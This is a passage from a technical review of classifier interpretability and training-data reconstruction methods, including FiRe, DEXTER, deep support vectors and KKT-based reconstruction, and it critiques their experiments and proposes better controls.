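Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, simplify this process by keeping the noise at one level throughout. Their generator, Pixel Mean Flow, turns a noisy picture into a clean one in a single pass. They train it separately on each dataset, without class labels. To edit a photograph x, the method works as follows:

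1. It mixes the photograph with random noise ε to give z₀ = 0.6x + 0.4ε.
2. It computes the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to the pixels and averages its size over 20 slightly noisy copies of the current clean picture, which is the photograph itself in the first round. It keeps the pixels with the largest values (the top 5% for smiles on the smaller face pictures), discards all but the largest connected patch, and widens that patch by two pixels.
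3. It computes a loss on the current clean picture, equal to the cross-entropy for the target class, plus 0.2 times a penalty for looking different from the original, plus 0.01 times a total variation penalty.
4. It passes the gradient of this loss back through the generator and changes the noisy picture, but only inside the patches selected so far. Everything outside them returns to z₀.
5. The generator produces a clean picture, and the method pastes the current patch of it, with softened edges, into the original photograph.
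6. If the classifier gives the result a target probability of at least 0.85, the search stops. Otherwise, it returns to step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

The size of the change in step 4 depends on the round k (counted from 0) and the current target probability p. After the first round, it is

0.02 · (k/14) · (0.85 − p)/0.85

If p is 0.425 in round 7, for example, both fractions are one half and the step size is 0.005. The steps grow if a picture takes many rounds and shrink as it approaches the threshold. Over 99% of the successful edits finish within 10 rounds, and making 1,000 of them takes 6.4 minutes.

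At a probability of 0.85, the target's logit is ahead by about 1.7, so the finished image is past the boundary. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would stop the search just after the image crosses the boundary.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on two collections of celebrity faces, with one classifier for smiling and one for age, and on chest X-rays, where the edit removes a pacemaker. The table compares it with MaskDiME. The split FID (sFID) compares edited pictures with photographs other than their originals.

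| Task and picture width | Edits that change the answer | FID, FiRe and MaskDiME | sFID, FiRe and MaskDiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, 128 pixels | 100% | 0.69 and 0.71 | 3.14 and 3.29 |
| Age, 128 pixels | 100% | 0.73 and 0.77 | 3.29 and 3.33 |
| Smile, 256 pixels | 99.9% | 1.98 and 2.51 | 17.9 and 18.1 |
| Age, 256 pixels | 99.9% | 3.02 and 4.43 | 18.6 and 19.4 |
| Pacemaker, 512 pixels | 100% | 17.4 and 22.0 | not reported |

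Guo and colleagues warn that the FID can be biased when most of a picture is unchanged, and the sFID reduces this bias. The two methods have nearly equal sFID scores. FiRe's main advantage is that it runs about three times as fast.

### How much of a counterfactual comes from the generator

The final patch consists of the generator's pixels, apart from some blending at the edges, and the rest of the image comes from the photograph. For a smile on a 128×128-pixel image of a face, the patch starts with at most 819 of the 16,384 pixels. The classifier determines where the patch is and in which direction the picture must change, but the generator determines what the teeth and lips look like, based on the thousands of faces it learned from.

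The noise level controls how much the generator can change the image. In tests on the 256-pixel smile images, a level of 0.2 kept the picture close to the original, but only 87.3% of edits changed the classifier's answer. At a level of 0.8, 99.9% of edits did, but the FID rose from 1.98 to 12.6.

The location of an edit is weaker evidence of what the classifier uses than it seems. Zeng and colleagues also tested a basic version that stays at one noise level but has no patches, adaptive step sizes or early stopping. It changed the classifier's answer in 95.2% of cases, with edits that spread beyond the mouth. Adding patches concentrated the edits around the mouth, so the full version's edits are localised partly because it restores everything outside the patch. The method also keeps only the largest connected patch, so it cannot show two separate regions changing in the same round. If a smile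 classifier used both the mouth and the eyes, the finished picture might show changes only to the mouth.

Guo and colleagues list two further problems with their method, both of which also apply to FiRe. Classifier gradients can be noisy when there are many classes, so the patch may be in the wrong place. There is also no known correct counterfactual to compare the result with. A high success rate shows that the edit is enough to change the classifier's answer, but not whether the classifier normally relies on the edited feature.

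### Using an adversarially trained classifier

Another way to get visible changes is to alter the classifier and leave out the generator. Adversarial training chooses the weights θ by solving

minimise over θ: Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε} ℓ(x_i + δ_i, y_i)

At each step, the training algorithm searches for the change to a picture, of length at most ε, that most increases the loss, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture.

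This makes faint patterns useless as evidence. Suppose a pattern has a strength of +0.1 in every ship picture and −0.1 in every car picture. An ordinary network can use it to tell ships from cars perfectly. If the algorithm may make changes of length 0.25, it can turn +0.1 into −0.15, so the network has to rely on stronger features, such as outlines and large areas of colour. The input gradients of such a network often look like rough sketches of parts of the object, while an ordinary network's look like noise.

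Without the weight condition, synthesis can be as simple as starting from noise or a photograph and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that favours the target class. Stopping when the classes tie gives a boundary image, and continuing gives a confident one. Paiton and colleagues used a boundary search of this kind, with no generator, to produce the boats that gained something like wheels. But the changes only became visible at about the twentieth direction. Even for an adversarially trained network, then, the nearest boundary image can look much like the original, and a clear picture needs a larger change than the smallest one that reaches the boundary.

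A viewer can see more in these images because less of their content comes from outside the classifier. However, they show only what the adversarially trained network has learned, and in Paiton and colleagues' comparison that network was also less accurate on unaltered pictures. Retraining an ordinary ResNet-50 this way in order to understand it would change what it has learned.

### Climbing away from the boundary

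Activation maximisation uses the same input gradients for a different purpose. It looks for the image that gives one class the highest possible score:

maximise z_y(x) − βR(x)

where R is an image prior that penalises unnatural pictures. In the two-point example, f(x) = x₁ − 1 keeps rising as x₁ increases, so the search has no natural end. A limit on the pixel values or the penalty R has to stop it. A boundary search ends when the score reaches zero.

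The two objectives also reward different features. Suppose grass adds 3 to both the deer logit and the horse logit, while antlers add 2 to the deer logit and 0 to the horse logit. Activation maximisation for deer favours grass over antlers. A boundary search from horse to deer favours antlers, because grass doesn't change the difference between the two logits. Activation maximisation can therefore show everything that raises a class score, including background, while a boundary image shows at best what separates two particular classes.

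Early activation-maximising images were often unrecognisable, so researchers used stronger image priors. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) compares several generations of the technique using an automatic score for image quality. A method from 2015 scores 0.37, one from 2016 that uses a generator scores 0.74, and DEXTER scores 0.94. A modern generator makes good-looking pictures whatever classifier it is paired with, so we can learn little about the classifiers from most of this improvement.

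### DEXTER: maximising a score through words

DEXTER is a form of activation maximisation that searches over words. It starts with an unfinished sentence of the form "a picture of a … with … and …". BERT, a language model trained to guess missing words, fills the gaps, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the result. The classifier then scores the picture, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the target class's probability. The search adjusts only a list of 768 numbers placed in front of the sentence, which influences the words BERT fills in.

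The gradient that reaches these numbers through the generator is very weak, so Carnemolla and colleagues add a second loss that favours the words with the best average results so far. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes with 100 pictures each, an average of 75 pictures per class activated the target class with this loss, compared with 12 without it.

Using only the class name as the prompt gave 65. DEXTER's advantage came almost entirely from the 15 classes for which the classifier relies heavily on background or other incidental features, where the number was 43 with the class name and 63 with DEXTER. For the other 15 classes, the numbers were 86 and 88. The spread between classes was large in every case.

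The words themselves can be informative. On a dataset that deliberately pairs most land birds with land backgrounds and most water birds with water, DEXTER found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds, none of which describes a bird. For a classifier of blond hair in celebrity photographs, it found "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

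DEXTER's results depend on what a short sentence can express and what Stable Diffusion can draw. If a classifier relied on a fine texture with no common name, DEXTER might not find words that reveal it. DEXTER also has no term that favours a tie between classes, so its images show what the classifier accepts confidently, not where its prediction changes. Replacing the target class with a soft label split equally between two classes would turn the same procedure into a boundary search.

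The table sets the methods side by side.

| Method | Starting point | Objective | Image prior | What a viewer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation | A real photograph | Shortest change that makes a wrong class win | Closeness to the photograph | Distance to the boundary and the class beyond it; almost nothing by eye |
| DeepDIG | Training pictures of one class | Equal probabilities for two classes | An autoencoder that stays close to the original | That ordinary-looking pictures lie on the boundary; little about what separates the classes |
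| FiRe | A real photograph mixed with noise | Target probability of at least 0.85 with a small, local edit | A generator trained on similar pictures | One visible change that is sufficient to change the answer |
| Adversarially trained classifier | Noise or a photograph | A tie or a higher target score | Mostly built into the classifier by its training | Large features that this classifier uses, which an ordinary one may not share |
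| Activation maximisation | Usually noise | Highest score for one class | A penalty or a generator | What raises a class score, including background |
| DEXTER | A sentence with gaps | Highest probability for one class | Stable Diffusion and BERT's vocabulary | Nameable objects and settings that the classifier associates with a class |

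## What the images have been said to reveal, and how that was tested

Lee and colleagues make their most specific claims about a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In its DSVs they picked out antlers for deer, pointed triangular ears for cats, and three dots on the face for dogs, and they conclude that the network uses these features to tell the animals apart. They call DSVs a global explanation, because the images are meant to describe the classifier's behaviour in general. Most explanation methods are local and mark the pixels that mattered for a single picture.

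Expectations can influence what people see in small, blurry pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, and someone who knows that a shape is labelled "deer" will readily see two lines above its head as antlers. The three dots on a dog's face are presumably its eyes and nose. Cats and deer have these too, so the dots could distinguish dogs only if they looked different in some way, which Lee and colleagues don't specify. They interpreted the images themselves and do not report asking anyone else to describe them without seeing the labels.

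They also compared the synthesised images with real ones by giving each class's training images multipliers and displaying the image with the largest next to a DSV made from noise. They describe the pairs as similar "at the pixel level" but give no measurement. Counting photographs with antlers would test the claim about deer. If 80 of the 100 deer photographs with the largest multipliers had antlers, compared with 40 of 100 random deer photographs, antlers would be linked to whatever the multipliers measure. If both counts were the same, we would learn from the selected images only that many deer in the training set have antlers.

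### Editing photographs by hand

Lee and colleagues tested their interpretation by editing photographs. They erased a deer's antlers and reshaped its ears into points, which lowered the network's confidence in "deer" and made it answer "cat". They also smoothed a cat's ears, which lowered the network's confidence in "cat". Adding antlers to that picture then changed the answer to "deer", and adding three facial dots instead changed it to "dog". The dog result appears only in the text, as the published figure labels the hand-edited pictures just "cat" and "deer".

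This is better evidence than the DSVs, because it changes a named feature in a real picture and records how the classifier responds. But Lee and colleagues do not say how many photographs they edited, how many versions of each edit they tried, or how often the classifier's label stayed the same. Those numbers matter because someone who expects antlers to produce the label "deer" may keep redrawing them until they do.

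Each example also combines two changes. When a deer loses its antlers and gains pointed ears, either change alone, or only the two together, could have produced the answer "cat". Testing four versions of each photograph would separate the effects: the original, one without antlers, one with pointed ears, and one with both changes. If removing the antlers alone usually changed the answer, the claim about antlers would be much stronger.

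The edits also need controls of equal size, because they are large compared with the distance to the decision boundary. An edit that recolours 60 of the 1,024 pixels and shifts each of their colour values by half the full range has a length of 6.7, about 30 times that of the change that made the ordinary ResNet-50 of Paiton and colleagues misclassify nearly every picture. The smaller change was designed to cause errors, but even a drawn shape adds edges and contrast that could disturb a network wherever they appear. Suitable controls would be the same antler strokes drawn beside the animal, or a branch of the same size and colour drawn on its head.

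The person making the edits should not know which feature is under test. An editor could be told to "remove this object and fill in the background" for antlers in some pictures and for a tree or a fence post in others. The network would then classify all the edited pictures, including those where the edit failed.

### Letting the loss make the edits

Lee and colleagues used the label-driven edits as a second test. When they relabelled a flower as "deer", antlers appeared in the image. They report similar changes in random CIFAR-100 pictures, where facial dots appeared when the target was "dog" and pointed triangular shapes when it was "cat".

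These edits don't need a human editor, but they are less independent of the original finding. The same loss and kind of classifier produced the antlers in the DSVs, so finding them again shows that the result doesn't depend on starting from noise, but not that the network needs antlers to recognise a deer. The change of class isn't a separate result either, because the loss pushes the picture until the network classifies it as the target.

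A stronger version would use a second classifier. If a network with the same architecture but different starting weights also classified the edited flower as a deer, the edit would contain something both networks respond to. Erasing only the antlers would then show whether the classification depends on them or whether the other changes are enough.

### A faint DSV can change the answer

In an appendix, Lee and colleagues mix a random photograph with a DSV. The mixture looks almost the same as the photograph, but the network assigns it the DSV's class. They compare this to an adversarial attack made without any gradient steps on the picture, and take it as a sign that one DSV contains far more information for telling classes apart than one photograph does.

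They do not give the proportions of the mixture, but a rough calculation suggests that even a small share could matter. If two pictures typically differ by 0.3 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, replacing 5% of one with the other moves it a distance of about 0.8. A smaller change, if deliberately chosen, is enough to make an ordinary network misclassify a picture, so a DSV apparently points in a direction to which the network is very sensitive. The obvious control would be to mix in an ordinary photograph from the DSV's class at the same strength.

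The experiment weakens the antler interpretation. A mixture that looks like the original photograph has no visible antlers, ears or dots, yet the network still responds to the part that came from the DSV. A DSV can therefore contain patterns that change the network's answer without contributing to anything a viewer would describe. Repeating the experiment with one DSV without its antlers and another containing only the antlers would show which part has the effect.

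### The argument about deer in winter

Lee and colleagues consider this network less suitable for recognising deer in winter, because deer have no antlers then. They say DSVs allow "causal predictions" of this kind. The claim about deer is the most useful in the paper, because it predicts a failure before anyone has observed it.

Even for a support vector machine, however, seeing antlers on every deer is not enough to predict the failure. Suppose each animal has two measurements, the strength of its deer-like body shape and the size of its antlers. If the only training points are a deer at (2,1) and a horse at (0,0), the support vector machine is

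f(x) = 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 1

A winter deer at (2,0) scores 0.6, so the machine still classifies it as a deer. If the training deer is at (1,2) instead, the formula becomes 0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1, and a winter deer at (1,0) scores −0.6 and is classified as a horse. The support vector for deer has antlers in both cases. We can predict how winter deer will be classified because the support vectors and their multipliers give the exact weight of each feature. Nobody has shown that a handful of DSVs give the same information about a deep network.

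The prediction can be tested without winter photographs, because females of most deer species never grow antlers. CIFAR-10's test set has 1,000 pictures of deer. People who do not know the network's answers could sort these into antlered, antlerless and unclear, and the network's accuracy could then be compared across the groups. If the network recognised 90% of 400 antlered deer and 80% of 600 others, the ten-point gap would be more than four times its standard error.

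Such a gap could have another cause. Photographs of antlered deer may show larger animals, plainer backgrounds or more side views, so the groups should match on these features as far as possible. It would also help to repeat the comparison on several networks trained on the same data. If the networks whose DSVs have prominent antlers lose the most accuracy on deer without antlers, the DSVs predict something about each network. If the gap is the same in every network, whatever its DSVs look like, a viewer could have made the prediction from the training photographs.

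### Choosing training images by their multipliers

Lee and colleagues also ask whether DSVs contain the information a classifier needs. A support vector machine needs only its support vectors, so by analogy, training images with large multipliers should be especially useful for training a new network.

One test trained a new network on the images with the largest multipliers in each class of CIFAR-10. With ten images per class, or 0.2% of the training set, the network reached a test accuracy of 33.69%, compared with 30.08% for ten random images per class and 10% for guessing. Each result has a spread of about 2 points between runs, so the 3.6-point gap is only modestly larger than that variation.

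The result suggests that the multipliers carry some information about which images are useful, consistent with Golbari and colleagues' finding that they pick out a small group of influential training images. It does not show that the useful images are the ones near the boundary. Comparing the images chosen by their multipliers with images chosen for their small margins would test this. So would a comparison with the most typical images of each class, which are often a good choice when a training set is very small.

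### Multipliers and class accuracy

The sum of the multipliers in each class also correlates strongly with the network's test accuracy on that class. Lee and colleagues find this intriguing because the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so its training accuracy can't be used to predict which classes will be difficult at test time. The correlation is based on ten points, one per class, from one network.

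Lee and colleagues write in the main text that they fitted a multiplier for each test image, but an appendix refers to the images behind the same graph as training data. The difference matters because, if they used test images with their correct labels, the test errors could have entered the calculation directly. In a homogeneous network with two classes, an image with multiplier λ, margin m and correct-class probability p contributes λ(1 − p)m to a sum that the weights fix at a positive value. An image with a margin of 2 contributes 0.24λ, while a misclassified image with a margin of −2 contributes −1.76λ. This favours small multipliers for misclassified images, so a class with many errors would end up with a small total, and the correlation would be little more than an indirect count of the errors.

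If the fit used training images, the finding is more interesting, because the weights and training data alone would predict which classes generalise poorly. Repeating the fit on only training images, for perhaps 20 networks, would settle whether they do.

The correlation also doesn't hold for the standard support vector machine, where the two classes always have the same total, however different their accuracies. Lee and colleagues treat the bias as one more weight, which makes the totals differ by exactly the bias. In the example with one deer and one horse, the totals are 0.4 for the deer and 1.4 for the horse, and the bias is −1.

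Individual multipliers do have a clear meaning for a linear classifier without a separate bias. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that almost every dataset allows only one set of multipliers in this case. Every point on the margin then has a multiplier above zero, and there are at most as many such points as input dimensions, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images. No such result guarantees that a deep network's multipliers are unique, so fitting them from a different starting point or for a different number of steps might rank the images differently. Lee and colleagues could check this by running the fit several times and comparing the rankings.

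### Training a new network on synthesised images

Dataset distillation compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images that can still train a useful classifier. Lee and colleagues use it to test DSVs by training a network on CIFAR-10, synthesising DSVs from its weights, and training a new network on the DSVs alone.

Without access to training photographs, the new network reached 21.68% accuracy with one DSV per class, 30.35% with ten and 39.35% with fifty. Because this search started from pictures in other datasets and used no image priors, the DSVs it produced may not look like those that Lee and colleagues display and interpret.

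Lee and colleagues compare DSVs with three established distillation methods. Gradient matching adjusts synthetic images until they change a network's weights in the same direction as real photographs do. The second method adds augmentation to gradient matching. Distribution matching makes the average features of the synthetic images match those of the real ones. All three need training photographs, and Lee and colleagues vary the number supplied. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

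| Synthetic images per class | Training photographs per class | DSVs | Gradient matching | With augmentation | Distribution matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 21.68 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 1 | 22.69 | 16.48 | 15.41 | 13.03 |
| 1 | 10 | – | 19.66 | 21.15 | 22.42 |
| 1 | 50 | – | 25.90 | 26.01 | 24.42 |
| 1 | 500 | – | 28.06 | 28.20 | 25.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 30.35 | – | – | – |
| 10 | 10 | 37.90 | 25.06 | 26.67 | 29.77 |
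| 10 | 50 | – | 36.44 | 36.63 | 36.63 |
| 10 | 500 | – | 43.55 | 44.66 | 47.96 |
| 50 | 0 | 39.35 | – | – | – |
| 50 | 50 | 53.56 | 41.22 | 41.29 | 48.93 |
| 50 | 500 | – | 52.00 | 52.19 | 60.59 |

DSVs outperform their rivals in every comparison where both use the same number of photographs. When the rivals use 500 photographs per class, only a tenth of the training set, they do better than DSVs in most cases. The exception is at fifty synthetic images per class, where DSVs made from 50 photographs per class slightly outperform both forms of gradient matching with 500 photographs per class. Fifty DSVs per class made without any photographs do worse than all three rivals with 50 photographs per class.

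The second column counts only the photographs that each method receives directly. The DSVs come from a network trained on all 50,000, so its weights contain information from all of them. In the row with one photograph per class, the other methods have only ten photographs. The comparison is fair for someone who has a trained network and almost no data, which is the situation Lee and colleagues have in mind. It doesn't show that DSVs summarise the same information more efficiently, which would require comparing them with another method that extracts images from the trained network, such as activation maximisation with the same starting pictures and augmentations.

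In the experiment on selected images, ten random training photographs per class gave 30.08%, close to the 30.35% from ten DSVs per class made without photographs. If Lee and colleagues trained the new networks in the same way in both experiments, ten DSVs were about as useful for training as ten ordinary photographs. Starting the search from real photographs raised the result to 37.90%, so the optimisation seems to add something to the photographs.

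Some entries in the table may be copying errors. Two methods have the same accuracy of 25.06% and spread of 1.20 in unrelated rows, and two methods in the same row both have an accuracy of 36.63% and a spread of 0.52. Correcting these entries would probably not change the overall picture, but the possible errors are a reason to want an independent repetition.

Lee and colleagues write that DSVs can reconstruct the model. This is true of a linear support vector machine, whose support vectors reproduce it exactly, including its mistakes. A network with an accuracy of 39.35% has recovered some of what the original learned, but it is a different classifier. If the original classified 80% of the test pictures correctly, the two would disagree on at least 40% of them. Measuring how often the two agree would be more informative than measuring accuracy, because the claim is about reproducing a particular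 classifier.

Lee, Lee and Kwak (2024), three of the four original authors, extended the method in a workshop paper, *Practical Dataset Distillation Based on Deep Support Vectors*. They combine it with distribution matching, which remains the main distillation method. On CIFAR-10, they report better results than with distribution matching alone, and conclude that DSVs add information that it misses. Because the authors overlap, this is not an independent replication. The paper also tests how useful the images are for training, but not whether people can read the classifier's criteria from them.

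### Judging a network by the images its weights give back

A network can reach high training accuracy by using a shortcut, such as a background or a mark that happens to accompany one class. In *Revealing Model Biases*, Mehmanchi, Nouri and Sabokrou (2023) propose detecting shortcuts by recovering training images from the weights. They reason that the recovered images will show recognisable objects if the network has learned the main objects, but not if it relies on something irrelevant.

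They planted a shortcut in each CIFAR-10 training picture by adding a small square, black for vehicles and white for animals. The square was always in the top left corner in the easiest version. In the two harder versions, it appeared at random in one of three or five places for each class. They trained one network on each version and one on unaltered pictures, then recovered images using the method of Haim and colleagues. The networks had the same three-layer design as in that earlier work, but each was trained on only 100 pictures, 50 per class.

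Mehmanchi and colleagues score a network by computing structural similarity (SSIM) in the same way as Haim and colleagues and averaging the ten best results. They use only ten because most recovered images are poor. For comparison, they measure the network's accuracy on the standard test pictures, which have no squares.

On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the square in a fixed corner had the lowest test accuracy and the worst recovered images. Networks trained with squares in varying positions did better on both measures than the network trained on unaltered pictures. Mehmanchi and colleagues suggest that a shortcut that is hard to detect may help a network learn. But there was only one network of each kind and 100 training pictures, so chance could also explain the small gains.

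They also tried a shortcut more like those found in real photographs, halving the contrast of vehicles and doubling that of animals. Another experiment used Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, to separate food from animals. The table lists these results alongside those of two networks trained on 500 unaltered pictures.

| Training pictures | Test accuracy | Average SSIM of the ten best |
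|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 500 unaltered | 77.1% | 0.518 |
| MNIST, 500 unaltered | 89.8% | 0.186 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 with altered contrast | 69.1% | 0.577 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 unaltered | 69.2% | 0.680 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 with square in a fixed corner | 65.0% | 0.635 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 100 with square in five places per class | 68.2% | 0.698 |

On Tiny ImageNet, the fixed square again gave the lowest score and the lowest accuracy, but the differences were small and the other two networks came out in the wrong order. Mehmanchi and colleagues think the squares are easy to recover and so raise the SSIM. That would be a problem for a score meant to fall when a network relies on a shortcut.

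Scores are not comparable between networks trained on different datasets. The most accurate network in the table, trained on MNIST, has by far the lowest score. Mehmanchi and colleagues explain that most of a digit picture is background, which the method recovers badly, and they recommend inspecting such images by eye.

A low score can also have causes unrelated to shortcuts. Haim and colleagues found that recovery became much worse when training started from weights of the usual size, and the number of images on the margin also affects recovery. The score therefore cannot be used to diagnose a shortcut without a comparable network that lacks one. Computing the score also requires the training images, and someone who has those could look for squares in them directly.

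*Revealing Model Biases* nevertheless includes a feature that the researchers know is there, which the DSV experiments lack. Its score shows whether the objects are missing from the recovered images, but not what the network learned instead. Mehmanchi and colleagues do not report asking viewers to find the square.

### Planting a feature for viewers to find

Combining the two approaches would directly test whether boundary exemplars explain a classifier. Researchers would train networks with a known shortcut and see whether people unaware of it can identify it from the exemplars. The test would need at least three kinds of network.

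| Training pictures | Value of the square to the network | What the deer exemplars should show |
|---|---|---|
| A yellow square on 90% of deer and on no other class | Helps to identify deer | The square |
| A yellow square on 90% of pictures in every class | None | No square |
| No squares | None | No square |

The network trained with squares in every class is the most important control, because methods that recover training images can reproduce features that were merely common in the data. If this network's exemplars also contained squares, a viewer could infer from a square what the training images looked like, but not what the classifier uses.

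A network may ignore a planted feature if the animals are easy enough to recognise, so the researchers would have to confirm that the first network relies on the square before showing anything to viewers. They could add the square to test pictures of other classes and count how many the network labels "deer", then compare its accuracy on deer with and without the square.

Viewers would then see exemplars without knowing which network produced them, and choose the shortcut from a list that includes "none". With eight options and 100 viewers, each judging one network, guessing would give about 12 or 13 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.3, so 25 correct answers would be clear evidence that viewers were not just guessing. Answers for the networks without a useful square would show how often people report a shortcut that does not exist. It would also help to have some viewers describe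 the images in their own words first, because a list can suggest an answer they would not have thought of.

Other viewers should see images made by activation maximisation and by the DSV procedure without its stationarity loss. If these work equally well, the weight condition adds nothing to the explanation. Another group should see random training photographs. A square on 90% of the deer would be obvious in these, so exemplars would be more useful only when the photographs are unavailable or the shortcut is hard to notice in them.

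The result could depend on which feature is chosen. The DSV procedure shifts, crops and mirrors its images, which makes it harder to recover a feature tied to one corner, and its total variation term penalises the edges of a small square. In their early preprint, Lee and colleagues also began the search at a low resolution, where a feature of a few pixels could disappear. The steps that make the images look natural may therefore remove the kind of shortcut a user wants to find. The test should include a square in a fixed place, a square that moves, a colour tint over the whole picture, and a natural object such as a fence.

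## Many different image sets fit the same weights

The conditions that define a DSV usually have many solutions, which can look very different from one another, as the two-point example shows. A viewer can therefore describe a DSV accurately and still be describing something the classifier does not use.

With a positive point at (2,0) and a negative one at (0,0), the support vector machine is f(x) = x₁ − 1, and both multipliers are ½. Suppose we replace (2,0) with two positive points, (2,t) and (2,−t), and give each a multiplier of ¼. All four conditions still hold, whatever the value of t:

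- Stationarity: ¼·(2,t) + ¼·(2,−t) − ½·(0,0) = (1,0), which is w, and ¼ + ¼ − ½ = 0.
- Primal feasibility: f(2,t) = f(2,−t) = 1 and f(0,0) = −1.
- Dual feasibility: all three multipliers are positive.
- Complementary slackness: all three points have a margin of exactly 1.

Training a support vector machine on the three new points would therefore return the same classifier. If t is 100, the second coordinate stands out most in the positive support vectors, even though the classifier gives it a weight of zero. If the first coordinate measured antlers and the second measured background brightness, a viewer would see one deer against a very bright background and another against a very dark one, and might conclude that the classifier uses the background.

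One image per class gives a viewer even less information. The points (2,5) and (0,5), with multipliers of ½, also satisfy every condition, since ½·(2,5) − ½·(0,5) = (1,0). Both images have a second coordinate of 5, so its contributions to the weights cancel. A feature matters to a linear classifier only if the weighted sums of the two classes differ in it. A viewer who sees antlers in the DSVs for deer therefore also has to check that the DSVs for other classes lack them before concluding that antlers matter.

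### Splitting and merging images in a ReLU network

In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Yehonathan Refael, Guy Smorodinsky, Ofir Lindenbaum and Itay Safran prove that image sets can be split in a similar way for ReLU networks. Their argument depends on the activation pattern of an image, which is the list of neurons that are switched on when the network processes it. A network with one hidden layer computes

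Φ(x) = Σ_j v_j ReLU(w_j·x + b_j)

If neuron j is on, the gradient of Φ is w_j·x + b_j with respect to v_j, v_j x with respect to w_j, and v_j with respect to b_j. Each is constant or changes linearly with x. The gradient at the average of two images with the same activation pattern therefore equals the average of their gradients. The same is true of deeper ReLU networks.

This allows two operations on any set of images that satisfies the stationarity condition:

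- **Merging.** Two images with the same label and activation pattern can become one. If their multipliers are 0.3 and 0.1, the merged image is three quarters of the first plus one quarter of the second, with a multiplier of 0.4.
- **Splitting.** An image x with multiplier λ can become x + αν and x − βν, where ν is any direction, provided that both new images keep the label and activation pattern of x. Their multipliers are βλ/(α+β) and αλ/(α+β).

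Replacing (2,0) with (2,t) and (2,−t) is a split with α = β = t. Neither operation changes the weighted sum of gradients, so the new images match the weights as well as the originals did, even if that match was only approximate.

The DSV method uses the gradient of the loss, which also depends on the network's probabilities. A split still works if the direction ν leaves all the logits unchanged, because the probabilities then don't change either. An ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 logits from 150,528 pixel values, so for each activation pattern at least 149,528 independent directions leave the logits unchanged. But a ResNet-50 has millions of ReLUs, and a small step may switch one and so change the pattern. The exact splits of a real photograph may therefore be too small to see. Larger differences between solutions are still possible, but these operations do not prove that they exist.

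### How far the alternatives can be from the training data

Refael and colleagues prove a much stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. If the training images do not span the whole input space and training has reached a KKT point, sets of images arbitrarily far from the training data satisfy the same KKT conditions. Every image in these sets is on the margin, so knowing the size of the smallest margin would not help an attacker reject them.

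The proof generalises the two-point example. Stationarity makes each neuron's weight vector w_j a weighted sum of training images. Any direction at right angles to every training image is therefore also at right angles to every w_j. Moving an image in that direction changes no neuron's input, so the image's activation pattern and score stay the same however far it moves.

Any dataset with fewer images than input values per image leaves such directions free. Haim and colleagues' 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with 3,072 values each, are an example. Their network had two hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover, but the argument about the first layer's weights still applies. Their 20 points on a circle, by contrast, span the plane and leave no free direction, which may help explain why the search recovered all 20 without an image prior. ImageNet probably leaves none either, because it has more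 than a million training images and only 150,528 input values per image.

The approximate version of the theorem covers data that are nearly flat in some direction and networks that have not quite reached a KKT point. Let γ be the furthest that any training image extends in direction ν, and ε the length of the remaining mismatch in the stationarity condition. An image x can then move by at least

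min_j |w_j·x + b_j| / (ε + γ|v_j| Σ_i λ_i)

in either direction without changing its activation pattern. (The version for exact KKT points omits |v_j|, apparently by mistake.) Suppose that the limiting neuron has an input of 0.5, |v_j| Σλ_i is 10, γ is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. The image can then move by 2.5. If further training reduces ε to 0.01, it can move by 4.5.

Refael and colleagues conclude that thorough training makes a network less vulnerable to reconstruction, but in Haim and colleagues' experiments, longer training improved the recovered images. Both can be right, because the theorem describes which solutions exist, while the experiments show which one a particular search finds.

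### Similar losses, different images

Refael and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the attacker's starting point. They generated 500 points on a sphere of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, labelled them by the sign of their first coordinate, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until its loss was about one ten-millionth. They then ran the reconstruction search several times, placing the starting candidates on spheres of different radii.

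All the runs ended with an objective between 330 and 332, but the further the starting radius was from 1, the further the five best reconstructions were from the real training points. The final objective is therefore almost no help in identifying which run came closest to the real points. However, 330 is far from zero, the value that the theorem's alternative sets would reach, so the runs may have found different poor fits rather than different solutions. Calculating the objective for the real training points would help to show which is the case.

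The second experiment used the CIFAR-10 network of Haim and colleagues and simulated training images with 0.5 or 5 added to every pixel value. An attacker unaware of the shift would start the search in the wrong place. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions retained vague features of a few training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed completely. Many reconstructions looked like averages of several training images, as merging would produce.

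This experiment has a flaw. Instead of training a new network on the shifted images, Refael and colleagues adjusted the first layer's biases so that the existing network gave each shifted image its old score. They argue that retraining would have led to the same network, but the shift changes the gradients. If every image moves by u, the weighted sum for neuron j becomes w_j + b_j u, while the adjusted network still has the weights w_j. The shifted images therefore don't satisfy the stationarity condition, and the mismatch is ten times as large for a shift of 5 as for 0.5. The search may have failed partly because the images it was meant to find were no longer a solution.

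The two-point example has the same problem if the bias counts as a weight, as it does in these networks. Training on (2,5) and (0,5) would then give the second coordinate a weight of −0.19 instead of zero. The theorem does not depend on this experiment.

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, tested the effect of the starting images more directly. They searched for images that would reproduce a classifier's weights when a new classifier was trained on them. They used two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 6,144 units, and started the search from three kinds of image. The table gives the squared distance between the original weights and those produced by training on the final images.

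| Starting images | Linear classifier | One hidden layer | Images at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 | Noise |
| The training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | The training images or close copies |
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 0.0030 | 0.0064 | The starting images |

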